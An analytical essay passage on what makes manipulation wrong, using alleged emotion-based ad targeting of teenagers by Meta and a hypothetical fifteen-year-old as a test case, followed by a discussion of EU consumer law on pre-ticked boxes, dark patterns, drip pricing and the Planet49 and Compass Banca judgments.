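The allegation became more specific in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook in 2011 and worked on policy there, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She said that the company, now called Meta, could tell when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* recounts the example of a girl deleting a selfie, which an advertiser might see as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. In written answers, *Questions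 for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) described the practice as widespread during her years at the company. She said Meta inferred people's moods from posts they had written or deleted, photos, private conversations and activity elsewhere on the internet, and added information from data brokers.

The same month, Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released messages between Facebook employees about the 2017 story. Grassley (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, then the company's vice-president for global public policy, asking whether "we can't confirm that we don't target on the basis of insecurity". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." Meta had not disputed the records' accuracy by September 2025, according to a release from Grassley's office, *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional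 Targeting of Children* (2025). The release also describes a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study, which asked 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 about social media and looked at which emotions led them to share branded material.

These records show that Facebook studied young people's feelings for marketing purposes, but not that it showed any particular teenager an advert because she was unhappy. They also suggest that its staff were less certain than the 2017 denial implied. The messages could reflect deliberate targeting, or an advertising system so automated that senior staff could not rule such targeting out. The 2014 study is weaker evidence than the senators suggested, because it examined why people share branded posts, not how to find unhappy users. Wynn-Williams's testimony remains the main evidence that the targeting took place.

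Meta had not fully answered the questions about it when Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote to the company again in March. In August 2026, Meta settled a separate lawsuit by 51 attorneys general for up to $17 billion. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include daily time limits and a night-time block for under-18s, but none of them concerns adverts chosen by mood. Meta denied liability, and a judge entered the settlement the day it was announced, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

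The alleged practice is a good test for theories of manipulation, whether or not the allegation is true. Suppose that Mia, who is fifteen, posts a selfie, decides she looks awful and deletes it. The platform infers that she feels bad about her appearance and, a minute later, shows her an advert for a face cream. It is labelled as an advert, everything in it is true, and the price is fair. Mia thinks about it and buys a jar.

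### What makes the advert manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Mia's case fits this definition well, because she sees the advert but doesn't know that deleting the photo triggered it. The paper gives a close parallel, in which a psychiatrist's adverts appear to people who seem depressed at the times of day when they feel worst.

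But plenty of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor what he wants, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what the other person is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses both as counterexamples. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one, because a target who sees through it can take it into account like any other influence. That may be true of many guilt trips, but the nagging teenager never tried to hide anything, and his method works because his parents can't ignore it. One could deny that nagging is manipulation, but a law that followed this definition would then miss apps that prompt users every day to turn notifications back on.

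The philosopher Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator hides his intentions, which always differ from the ones he projects. This account still doesn't cover nagging, and it also implies that the advertiser isn't manipulating Mia, because she knows the company wants to sell her face cream.

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means that the target does not deliberate at all, as in popular stories about subliminal messages, Mia was not manipulated, because she thought about the cream before buying it. If it includes every non-rational influence, too many things count as wrongful manipulation, including graphic pictures of diseased lungs that give smokers no new information. Massimo Renzo's intermediate view is that a manipulator uses people's ability to reason but interferes with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Mia's advertiser does not mind her thinking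 about the cream, as long as she is in a mood that favours buying it. But it is difficult to decide which reasons count. Mia wants clearer skin and the cream provides it, so by one standard she reasoned well.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account is more specific about what goes wrong. In it, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make the target fall short of these ideals. On this view, manipulation is a kind of trickery that need not involve a lie. Mia believes nothing false, but the advert keeps her attention on her skin when a friend would have changed the subject. However, Mia was already unhappy when the advertiser reached her, and if the targeting works, much of its commercial value comes from not having to create the mood. Anyone who defines manipulation as trickery has to decide whether exploiting a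 distorted state of mind counts as causing one.

An account of manipulation as distortion also needs a standard for what counts as distorted, and someone has to set it. Noggle's early account relied on the manipulator's own view, so a marketing manager who sincerely thinks every teenager should worry about her skin would not be manipulating Mia with this advert. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, but then somebody has to judge how much a fifteen-year-old ought to worry about her skin.

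Trickery does not explain nagging either. Noggle's *Mistake Account* (2025) tries to cover it by defining manipulation as influence that works through a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice (one against the person's own better judgement). Some parents do buy the phone against their better judgement. Others decide that a quiet house is worth the money, and they may have made no mistake even though their son nagged them.

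The definition of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion fits nagging easily but is hard to apply to Mia, because nothing bad happens to her if she scrolls past. Most writers who use this definition claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition includes both deception and playing on a supposed weakness, so it covers Mia and probably the parents as well. But it doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

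Michael Klenk suggests that the common element is carelessness. On his account, a manipulator does not care whether his method of influence reveals any reason for the target to do what he wants. The nagging son does not care whether his twentieth request contains a better reason than his first. Mia's platform shows the advert in the minute after the deletion because adverts sell then, and nobody asks whether she is in a good state to judge a face cream. Klenk's definition covers both cases, even if nobody meant Mia harm. But it is very broad. A shopkeeper who plays slow music because customers then buy more wine is just as indifferent to their reasons, and a legislature could hardly ban everything of that kind.

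Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, none of them required in every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. In Mia's case, that feature could be that the platform watched her, that it picked a weak moment without telling her, or that a company made money from a child's unhappiness. Each would lead to a quite different explanation of the wrong.

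### How much autonomy explains

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that manipulation, like coercion, subjects one person's will to another's. He added that both have come to express contempt for their targets, whatever the consequences in a given case. That would explain why Mia could feel insulted even if she likes the cream.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation damages autonomy in two ways. It can lead people towards ends they have not chosen, and it can lead them to act for reasons that are not their own. Mia might have been saving for a concert when she bought the cream. If someone asks why she bought it, she will say that it looked good, but she won't mention the deleted selfie because she doesn't know it played a part. Susser and colleagues regard the money as a secondary harm. They argue that even a well-meaning manipulator who secretly gets a man to eat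 better harms him by making him "opaque to himself". He would be like someone whose lifelong bad habit disappeared overnight, glad of the change but perhaps unsure what had happened to him. They accept that the benefits can occasionally outweigh this harm, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save someone's life.

Philosophers of business were already arguing about advertising and autonomy in the 1980s. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had compared the consumer to a man beset by demons that made him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom controls people in this way. Culture instils most of our desires, including the desire for good music, and nobody concludes that those desires are not our own. Arrington's test for whether a desire is autonomous, similar to Frankfurt's, was whether the person accepts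 or disowns it. A man who buys hair dye after seeing an advert usually does not disown his wish to look younger.

Roger Crisp objected in 1987 that people cannot disown the effects of a technique they have not noticed. A shopper may be content with her desire for a product but still not want anyone to produce her desires by hidden suggestion. If she knew how the advert had worked on her, she might reject the desire. Christman's later test of alienation has the same structure.

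Crisp's question is better, because Beth's contentment after the brainwashing showed that acceptance is not enough. Arrington may still be right that advertising rarely has this effect. Michael Phillips assembled a large body of research in 1997 and argued that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. The dispute also fits Mia imperfectly, because she already wanted to look better and the advertiser only chose the moment when she wanted it most. Arrington's defence would probably clear the advert for that reason, although the timing is what people find objectionable. Crisp's test does take it into account, because the result depends on whether Mia would still want the cream if she knew about the timing. How much the timing affects sales is a separate question, and Wynn-Williams's testimony that advertisers believe in it does not settle that.

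### Manipulated people who still govern themselves

In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argued that our obligation not to manipulate or deceive one another "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". One of her reasons is that manipulation does not take away the target's choice, and the manipulator usually relies on the target to make it. Mia looked at the advert, considered the price and decided for herself.

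Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. People often manipulate each other in courtship, for example by hiding their worst habits on a first date or waiting a day to answer a message to avoid seeming too keen. Hardly anyone would want a love life without any of this, so Buss concludes that manipulation is often harmless and sometimes valuable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies for defenders of the autonomy view. They can say that the manipulation people would welcome is not the wrongful kind, which seems reasonable but doesn't explain what makes the other kind wrongful. They can also use a broader notion of autonomy that includes being able to achieve one's own ends. Someone with authentic values who reasons well may still fail to achieve her ends because her beliefs are false.

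The broader notion has a drawback, because it implies that ordinary bad luck reduces autonomy too. If Mia misreads a label and buys the wrong cream, she fails to achieve her ends just as surely as if the company had lied to her, but nobody has wronged her. So even when manipulation reduces autonomy, that reduction cannot be all that makes it wrong. The way the other person brought it about must also matter.

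Cases in which manipulation protects autonomy suggest the same thing. A woman has decided, after much thought, to leave an abusive partner. When she wavers, a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but an honest way of doing it would have been better. An autonomy theorist can reply that the friend briefly reduced the woman's autonomy to protect it in the long run, but this requires us to believe that she governed herself less when she stuck to her own decision.

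A Kantian explanation handles both examples better. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as good as any other if it works. The wrong is then treating a person as a device to operate, which a well-meaning friend can do but a misread label cannot. Renzo's version even uses Buss's point, since it holds that Mia did make her own choice and that the advertiser used her ability to choose as a means to its own ends.

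### Rights, exploitation and power

Sophie Gibert (2023) defends a Reductive View, on which the wrong of manipulation is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". The target's complaint is that someone interfered with what she had a right to, whether or not her later action was autonomous. Buss could be right that Mia governed herself throughout, and the company would still have wronged her if it had no right to use her deleted photo in this way.

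We can test this by comparing the advert with a billboard that a cosmetics company rents opposite Mia's school in the week of the class photographs, knowing that many pupils will be worried about their looks. The billboard exploits the same insecurity, but the company has collected no data about anyone. Most people would probably find it much less objectionable than the advert on Mia's phone, which supports Gibert's view, since the obvious difference is the surveillance. But the billboard still seems a little shabby, and Gibert has to find a right that it infringes or accept that it wrongs nobody. Critics add that any such right must be one we already have reason to believe in, because otherwise a defender could invent a new right for every awkward case.

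A simpler explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it reduces people's welfare. It often costs them money, and in close relationships it can lead to subordination and abuse. Harm makes manipulation worse, but few philosophers think harm is the only thing wrong with it, because then nobody could object to manipulation that does them good. A law based on welfare would also need someone to judge which choices are bad. The critic Sarah Skwire made a related point about *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe a range of sales practices as manipulative. Skwire suspected that they called the practices manipulative because they thought the resulting purchases were irrational.

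If the wrong is exploitation, meaning that one party takes unfair advantage of another's weakness, then the company can be at fault even if the cream is good value and Mia was right to buy it. It went looking for an unhappy child because she would be easier to sell to. Exploitation also explains why her age matters so much. The hidden-influence definition does not, because the advert's timing would be just as invisible to a woman of forty. But it is hard to say when an advantage is unfair, since an umbrella seller who comes out when it rains also profits from other people's bad moments.

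In the republican tradition, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never does. Facebook replied in 2017 that nobody had used the research to target adverts. If that is true, there was no manipulation and nobody lost any autonomy. But as Susser and colleagues point out, the company did not deny that it could have used its data that way. Anyone worried about domination will object to that ability itself. Children often resort to manipulation because they have no better way to get what they want, so a concern with domination also makes it easier to forgive the nagging teenager.

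### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation as Theft*, Cass Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and gives two reasons. The Kantian reason is that manipulation, like lying, takes away people's agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist reason is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator replaces a better-informed choice with a worse-informed one. Sunstein thinks the right holds against officials as well as companies, which raises the question of whether some government nudges violate it.

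The welfarist argument is convincing for most adults, who know what they need the money for, but it is weaker for Mia. A platform that has studied millions of teenagers may predict better than she can how she will feel about the cream in a week. But it uses this knowledge to sell her things, and its interests differ from hers, which would be a problem however much it knew.

Sunstein is more cautious about turning the moral right into a general legal one. The law does not punish all lies, let alone all unkindness, and a ban on manipulation as such would be vague and too broad. Companies could not tell in advance what it prohibited, and officials could use it against any persuasion they disliked. Sunstein would begin with particular practices, especially those that amount to taking people's money without their real agreement. The 2025 book *Manipulation* therefore proposes a legal right against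 certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition is enough. The disagreement over nagging then matters less, because a legislature can prohibit hidden charges without deciding whether teenagers who nag their parents are manipulating them.

### What a law would have to prove

The explanations differ over what a regulator would have to establish before acting against Mia's advert.

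| What is wrong with the advert | Must the company have intended it? | Would telling Mia cure it? | Must a regulator show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces her autonomy | Not for the damage itself, though some definitions of manipulation require intent | Only if she understands enough to discount the influence | No, beyond the effect on her decision |
| It treats her as a device | Yes, or it must at least have been indifferent to her reasons | No | No |
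| It infringes another right, such as privacy | Depends on the right | Only if she also gives valid consent | Usually not |
| It makes her worse off | No | Only if she then chooses better | Yes, actual or likely |
| It exploits her | It must at least have known about the weakness it used | No | No, an unfair gain is enough |
| It reflects domination | No | Only if someone can then stop the company | No |

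Intent is hard to prove when software chooses the moment to show an advert. A system that tries thousands of combinations and keeps whatever sells could start using deleted selfies as a signal without any employee having decided to target unhappy girls. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so they would have to find the intention in the design of the system or the decision to keep using it. Klenk's approach is easier to turn into a rule. So is Marcia Baron's suggestion that someone manipulates if they aim to get another person to do something and are reckless about the means. A regulator could then ask whether the company checked what its system had learned. The messages between Kaplan and Sherman would be relevant evidence under such a rule, even if neither knew of any deliberate targeting.

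If manipulation is wrong because it is secret, disclosure seems to be the remedy. Susser and colleagues argue that a bare notice is not enough, because the target also needs to know who is influencing her, how and why. Even a complete notice might not help Mia. If the company told her that she was seeing the advert because she seemed unhappy with her looks, nothing would be hidden, but she might feel worse and buy more. On the exploitation view, the company would have behaved just as badly.

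A requirement to show harm would exclude most cases like hers. She has lost at most the price of a jar of cream, and it would be hard to prove that she would not have bought it the next day anyway. The EU's AI Act nevertheless ties its ban on manipulative AI to significant harm. The alternative is to treat manipulation like trespass, for which a landowner in English law can sue without showing any damage. That approach fits Raz's and Gibert's accounts, but it would allow complaints about trivial influences, so the legislature would have to define the forbidden conduct narrowly.

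The EU has already done this for children. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show a user adverts based on profiling with personal data if they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. If Mia lived in the EU, a regulator could act against the advert she saw without proving what the company intended, what she understood or whether the cream was worth the money. The billboard outside her school would still be legal. Extending the ban to adults would need a further argument, because some adults would rather see adverts chosen to suit them and are entitled to make that choice.

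## Pre-ticked boxes: how EU law defines a self-determined decision

EU law mostly leaves adults to deal with the adverts that companies choose for them, but it is much stricter about how companies get them to agree to something. Its rules on pre-ticked boxes are the clearest example.

### Two rules against pre-ticked boxes

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The traveller who paid for flight insurance she did not want had not noticed the ticked box. Another passenger might notice it and leave it ticked because unticking it feels like giving up cover he already has. A third might assume that the airline ticks whatever most people need, and a fourth might have meant to buy insurance anyway. They all pay the same amount, and the airline cannot tell from its records which of them made a decision.

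Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main product. If the trader infers consent from a default that the consumer has to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, the consumer can claim the extra payment back. Brenncke points out that this applies even when the box is in plain view and the buyer has thought about it. A passenger who saw a pre-ticked box for insurance and wanted the insurance can therefore claim a refund too. Brenncke describes the rule as a "legislative generalization" that pre-ticked boxes exploit biases and bypass reflection, and admits that the generalization is controversial.

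In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a pre-ticked box that affected users' data rather than their money. Planet49, a gaming company, ran an online prize draw in Germany in September 2013. Below the fields for entrants' names and addresses were two boxes. One was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part, which allowed sponsors to contact them by post, phone, email or text message. The other was already ticked, but entrants could untick it and still enter the draw. It allowed Planet49 to place cookies, small files that would record what entrants did on advertising partners' websites so that the company could match adverts to their interests.

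A German appeal court had accepted the pre-ticked box because the text was clear enough and users would realise they could untick it. The CJEU held that consent requires active behaviour. The EU's original cookie rule had only given users a right to refuse, but a 2009 amendment required them to have given their consent. The CJEU added that nobody could objectively establish whether a user who left the box ticked had agreed, since she might not have read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the draw did not count as consent to cookies either, because consent has to be specific. Planet49 also had to tell users how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them.

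The judges held that a company that wants to rely on a user's decision must ask for it in a way that produces evidence of one. They did not claim that everyone who leaves a box ticked has failed to decide. The requirement of evidence is the most useful point here because it spares regulators from having to find out what each user was thinking.

But active consent is only part of a self-determined decision, because a click is weak evidence of an informed choice. Beside the draw's other box, which entrants had to tick, a link opened a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. If an entrant did not remove enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 for her. Someone who ticked this box quite possibly did so because she wanted the prize, without opening the list. The CJEU did not decide whether consent is free when it is a condition of entry, because the German court had not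 asked.

### From required information to a model decision

The EU's rules on dark patterns mention autonomy without defining it. Brenncke reconstructs a definition from the information paradigm, the EU's practice of requiring traders to inform consumers and then letting them choose. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this approach to the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, in which the CJEU preferred informing consumers over prohibiting commercial practices.

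The reconstruction begins with the claim that information enables consumers to make informed decisions. Brenncke argues that this can only be true if consumers are able to do four things with the information that the law requires traders to provide:

1. They can pay attention to it, read it and remember it for long enough.
2. They can understand it correctly.
3. They can consider it carefully before deciding.
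4. They can base their decision on it rather than on something else.

When people consider information, it gives them reasons for or against a purchase, and they know what those reasons are. Brenncke therefore defines a model self-determined decision as one in which the consumer correctly understands the required information, bases her decision on it, and is aware of the reasons it gives her and could use them to explain her choice. A traveller makes such a decision if she reads that a policy costs €30 and covers hospital bills abroad, remembers that her health insurance does not cover them, and buys the policy for that reason.

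This standard is demanding, and hardly anyone meets it when making small purchases. But on Brenncke's reading, EU law protects only the ability to make such decisions, so the traveller may still buy the insurance because her sister always does. Brenncke supports this reading with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law on unfair selling, which refers to impairing "the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". Emiliou (2024), who as an advocate general advises the CJEU's judges before they rule, reads the phrase the same way in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*. On this reading, a practice can impair a consumer's ability to make an informed decision even if she would not have made one anyway.

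A demanding standard therefore doesn't let the state intervene in every careless purchase. Under the same definition in the 2005 directive, the impairment of the consumer's ability to make an informed decision must also cause her to take a decision she would not have taken otherwise. A confusing page that changes nobody's decision may be bad for autonomy in Brenncke's sense without being unfair under the directive.

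Legislators have gradually made the assumptions behind the paradigm more realistic. Companies that sell packaged investment products to the public must provide a key information document, which must be short because investors might not use a long one. Its title must appear prominently at the top of the first page. When the European Commission proposed these rules, it observed that moving the costs to a back page can strongly affect how important investors think those costs are. Brenncke infers that a model decision needs only the essential information, and that layout affects whether people can use it. A bad layout can stop people from understanding a product, which helps to explain the EU's growing interest in dark patterns.

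### Why this does not require rational consumers

Brenncke disagrees with the many legal scholars who think that the information paradigm treats consumers as the rational actors of economic theory. Brenncke argues that rational choice theory concerns what people choose and how their choices fit together, while a model self-determined decision depends on how they reach a choice. Suppose that a passenger picks an insurance policy at random and happens to get the best one for him. A perfectly rational actor would have picked the same policy, but the passenger had no reason for choosing it. His neighbour reads the terms, sees that her policy is expensive for what it covers, and buys it because her father never flew without insurance. Her purchase may be a poor one, but she understood it and can explain why she made it.

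Brenncke also notes that the official review of the rules on investment documents has to assess whether investors understand the products better. To Brenncke, this suggests that understanding is valuable in itself, whatever its effect on returns. The evidence is modest, since legislators may have chosen understanding because they expect it to lead to better investments and find it easier to measure.

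The theory uses economic rationality only to define biases. The biases that dark patterns exploit are systematic departures from what a rational economic actor would do, so it is important not to treat every use of a bias as a violation of autonomy. A funny beer advert gives nobody much reason to buy the beer, and the 2005 directive accepts exaggerated advertising that nobody is meant to take literally. In a companion article, *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, Brenncke (2023) argues that exploiting biases is wrong when it violates autonomy, rather than because it makes consumers worse off. The theory therefore needs a way to identify violations without relying on financial loss.

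### Article 25 and the six categories

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise "materially" distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule covers services such as social networks and online marketplaces, but not an airline that sells its tickets on its own website. The article names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: giving some choices more prominence than others, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

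Recital 67, in the act's explanatory preamble, defines dark patterns and adds further examples, such as default settings that are difficult to change. It also states that lawful advertising practices are not in themselves dark patterns. Brenncke examined a draft provision that closely followed Article 25 but applied to financial contracts sold at a distance. That provision has since become law, and Better Regulation lists it in the Consumer Rights Directive as Article 16e, "Additional protection regarding online interfaces".

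Companies and regulators can disagree widely about what words such as "materially" and "free" mean. Brenncke proposes six categories of autonomy violation that are more specific.

| Category | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining required information | Causes consumers to ignore or misunderstand information the law requires | A shop places a fee between blocks of eye-catching but irrelevant text |
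| Deception | Causes a false belief on which consumers base their decision | A double negative makes people agree to share data when they think they have refused |
| Agreement without reflection | Causes consumers to enter a contract without thinking about its content | A green button that normally starts the next level of a game suddenly buys something |
| Negative friction | Puts unreasonable time, effort or emotional cost in the way of a decision | Users can accept all cookies with one click but must switch off fifty individually to refuse |
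| Non-neutral presentation | Steers consumers towards one of the options they are asked to choose between | "Agree to all" is much more prominent than "Reject all" |
| Manipulation | Intentionally and covertly exploits consumers in one of the other five ways | A company deliberately hides a fee to profit from buyers who overlook it |

Whether a design counts as friction or non-neutral presentation depends on its effects. Brenncke does not think autonomy requires leaving a service to be exactly as easy as joining it, so a second click to leave is harmless if it deters nobody. A slightly larger button is acceptable if it doesn't effectively steer people. This is sensible, since no layout is perfectly neutral, but it means a regulator needs evidence of what users do. Brenncke gives no figure for how many users a design must steer before it falls into either category.

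A bigger problem is that Brenncke derived the categories from practices that EU legislators had already singled out, to avoid importing a philosophical theory that might not fit the legislation. The categories help interpret Article 25 and spot new designs that resemble regulated ones. They also show that the EU's rules fit together as protections of autonomy, but they are a much weaker argument that the rules are right, because a critic who rejects the rules has no reason to accept categories derived from them.

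Brenncke starts from Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden, intentional exploitation, but uses the other five categories to determine when exploitation violates autonomy. Oddly, this means that showing fifteen-year-old Mia an advert for face cream after she deleted a selfie may not be manipulation, because none of the five categories clearly applies. The advert hid no required information and caused no false belief. Mia thought about the cream before she bought it, nothing made it hard to refuse, and nobody gave her a skewed set of options. However, both the categories and Article 25 are about interfaces, and the timing of an advert may not count as part of one.

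### A $100 room that costs $145

Brenncke discusses drip pricing, in which a seller reveals extra charges gradually during a purchase. Brenncke's example is a hotel that advertises a room at $100 a night and adds compulsory fees just before the end. Suppose the fees are $25 for resort facilities, $15 for cleaning and $5 for Wi-Fi. Dana sees the room at $100 and passes over a similar hotel nearby that advertises $130 with everything included. She spends fifteen minutes choosing dates and entering her details before the last page shows a total of $145.

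If the page led Dana to believe that $100 was the full price, the hotel deceived her. Brenncke holds that the correct total on the last page does not undo the deception, because she had already decided to start a time-consuming booking based on a false belief. She had also decided against the hotel across the road.

EU traders must state the total price, so the hotel may also have undermined information it was required to provide. People tend to adjust too little from the first number they see when others follow. Dana might confirm the booking vaguely thinking that she is paying about $120, when the total is $145. This complaint is weaker if the last page shows the total in large type.

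She might instead understand that she is paying $145 and remember the cheaper hotel, but carry on because she doesn't want to have wasted fifteen minutes. Brenncke counts this as negative friction. The hotel could have included compulsory fees in the advertised price, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for leaving them out.

Which category applies depends on Dana's thought process. Brenncke reports that researchers disagree about why drip pricing works, although the most common explanation is that people hold on to the first number they see. A legislator doesn't need to settle this, because a rule requiring advertised prices to include compulsory fees would prevent all three problems.

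Drip pricing can make even people with no bias pay more. A rational Dana would ignore the fifteen minutes she has already spent and consider only the time a new booking would take. If that time is worth $10 to her, she should switch, because she would save $15 on the room. If it is worth $20, she should stay and pay $145, which is $15 more than she would have paid had she seen both full prices at the start. So the case for regulating fees disclosed late does not rest entirely on human irrationality.

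Now suppose the hotel across the road charges $160. Dana has ended up with the cheaper room, so she lost no money by learning of the fees late. On Brenncke's account, the hotel still violated her autonomy if it made her believe the room cost $100. A theory based on autonomy differs most clearly from one based on money in cases like this. Some readers will think a false belief that lasts fifteen minutes and causes no loss is too trivial for the law. Brenncke can partly agree, since not every violation of autonomy justifies a ban. But a rule that requires full prices would cost an honest hotel very little.

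### The average consumer and *Compass Banca*

If Dana's case came before a court under the 2005 directive, the judge would ask how the "average consumer" would typically react, rather than what Dana herself was thinking. This imaginary person is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, and the judge takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. According to the directive's preamble, the test is not statistical, and courts have to use their own judgement.

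Many scholars concluded that the average consumer was rational and therefore had no biases to exploit. If so, the directive could do little about dark patterns. Brenncke gives this uncertainty as one reason the EU wrote an express rule into the Digital Services Act. The CJEU had the chance to resolve the uncertainty in *Compass Banca*, a case about an Italian lender.

Between January 2015 and July 2018, Compass Banca offered optional insurance to people who were taking out personal loans. The policies covered events unrelated to the loan, such as health problems. Customers signed both contracts at the same time, and the Italian competition authority found that many believed the loan and the insurance came as a single package. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. According to Emiliou, the bank instead offered to ask customers a week after they signed whether they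 still wanted the insurance, and to pay that week's premium itself. The authority thought this insufficient and fined the bank €4.7 million.

Under the authority's proposal, a customer would have had to come back and sign before she was insured, much like ticking an empty box. The bank's proposal was closer to a pre-ticked box, because she would already be insured when the bank contacted her. The case also shows the limits of the active consent that the judges had required in *Planet49*, because Compass Banca's customers had all signed for their insurance.

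Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economic theory or a person with limited ability to process information. Emiliou advised that the concept is flexible enough to include the latter. A consumer can be "reasonably" observant without being perfectly so, and people who always acted rationally would hardly need a directive against practices that distort their behaviour. A court might, for example, expect little calm reflection from someone who buys a product under emotional stress.

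In its judgment of November 2024, the CJEU left *homo economicus* out of its reasoning but agreed that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. As *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on a consumer law blog, explains, the court does not treat a practice as unfair merely because a bias exists. It must also be "duly established" that the practice, in the particular circumstances, would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably informed and observant person.

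The CJEU also declined to treat Compass Banca's sales method as unfair in all circumstances, because it was not on the directive's list of practices that are always unfair. The method was not automatically "aggressive" either, because presenting two offers together does not necessarily put pressure on anyone. It could still be misleading if it gave customers the impression that they could not have the loan without the insurance, and the Italian courts would have to decide whether it did. This resembles Raz's distinction between interfering with people's options and interfering with how they decide, since a practice that leaves every option open and applies no pressure can still be unlawful because of what it leads people to believe.

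A national authority may order a waiting period once it has established that a practice is unfair, provided that no equally effective measure would restrict the business less. It may not impose waiting periods on traders in general as a precaution. A waiting period resembles the brief stop at Mill's bridge, since customers can still buy the insurance after seven days, but the authority must first show that the bank acted unfairly.

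Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious change and think the threshold for proving unfairness seems rather high. They also expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. This seems likely, because it is unclear what would count as proof. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of borrowers believed the insurance was compulsory. The test is not statistical, so this figure can't settle whether the average consumer would believe it. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that judges really have to decide how much protection consumers should get, which is a normative question. If so, the standard has the same problem as soft paternalism in general, because somebody has to decide how careful people ought to be.

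The judgment also affects Article 25, which does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive already covers. The more willing courts are to recognise biases under the directive, the fewer practices Article 25 will cover. This may disadvantage consumers, because the directive requires a changed purchase or similar decision and Article 25 does not mention one.

### Harmless habits and good defaults

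A man reorders the same coffee every month with one click and never looks at the price. The shop designed the button so that he wouldn't have to think. If Brenncke's category of agreement without reflection is taken literally, the button seems objectionable because its design causes him to enter a contract without considering its content. Brenncke would answer that the man has decided how to use his attention and could read the details if he wanted to. That is plausible, but the shop's design and the man's preference both explain why he does not reflect.

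A better test would be whether he knows what the button does. The man knows that he is buying coffee, while the player who presses the green button in a game thinks she is starting the next level. Brenncke's examples mostly fit this narrower test, since they involve costs that consumers don't know they are incurring. The test would also let shops keep saving their customers time.

People can have good reasons for leaving a default alone. Brenncke cites an argument by Sunstein that not every default exploits a bias. A customer who accepts a shop's standard delivery option may reasonably assume that it suits most people. The passenger who leaves the insurance box ticked may be reasoning the same way, though the assumption is riskier because the airline earns money from the option it has selected. Governments also use defaults, for instance to enrol workers in pensions, so using a default cannot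 always be wrong.

The best defence of Article 22 is therefore that it does little harm when it applies to a pre-ticked box that damages nobody's autonomy. A passenger who wants insurance has to tick a box, and one who overlooked the charge can get her money back without proving what she noticed. The rule covers only extra payments, so it doesn't affect a pre-selected standard delivery option that adds nothing to the price. A case-by-case test like the one in *Compass Banca* would spare the airline when most passengers had really chosen the insurance, but the authorities would have to prove how the box affected people in each case.

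### Whether information is enough

There is plenty of evidence that consumers have limited time, attention and skill, which is awkward for a theory based on their ability to read, understand and use information. If nobody can make sense of a forty-page loan contract, hiding page 31 does not take away an ability that anyone had. Brenncke accepts that these limits make required information less effective but still uses the information paradigm as the standard for judging dark patterns. The standard works well for the total price of a hotel room, which almost anyone can understand if the hotel displays it properly. It works less well for the customers of Compass Banca, who needed money, faced complicated contracts and had little time to consider the offer.

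Votta (2026), in *Autonomy in the Age of Transparency*, a master's thesis on the Digital Services Act, argues that transparency is necessary but cannot secure autonomy by itself, because it can overload users with information while leaving platforms in control of the design. This is a convincing criticism of disclosure duties, but a weaker one of Article 25, which restricts the design itself. Votta's concern about power still applies to platforms that follow Article 25, because they decide which options to offer. Planet49, for example, could have left both of its boxes unticked and still required people to agree to hear from its sponsors before entering the draw.

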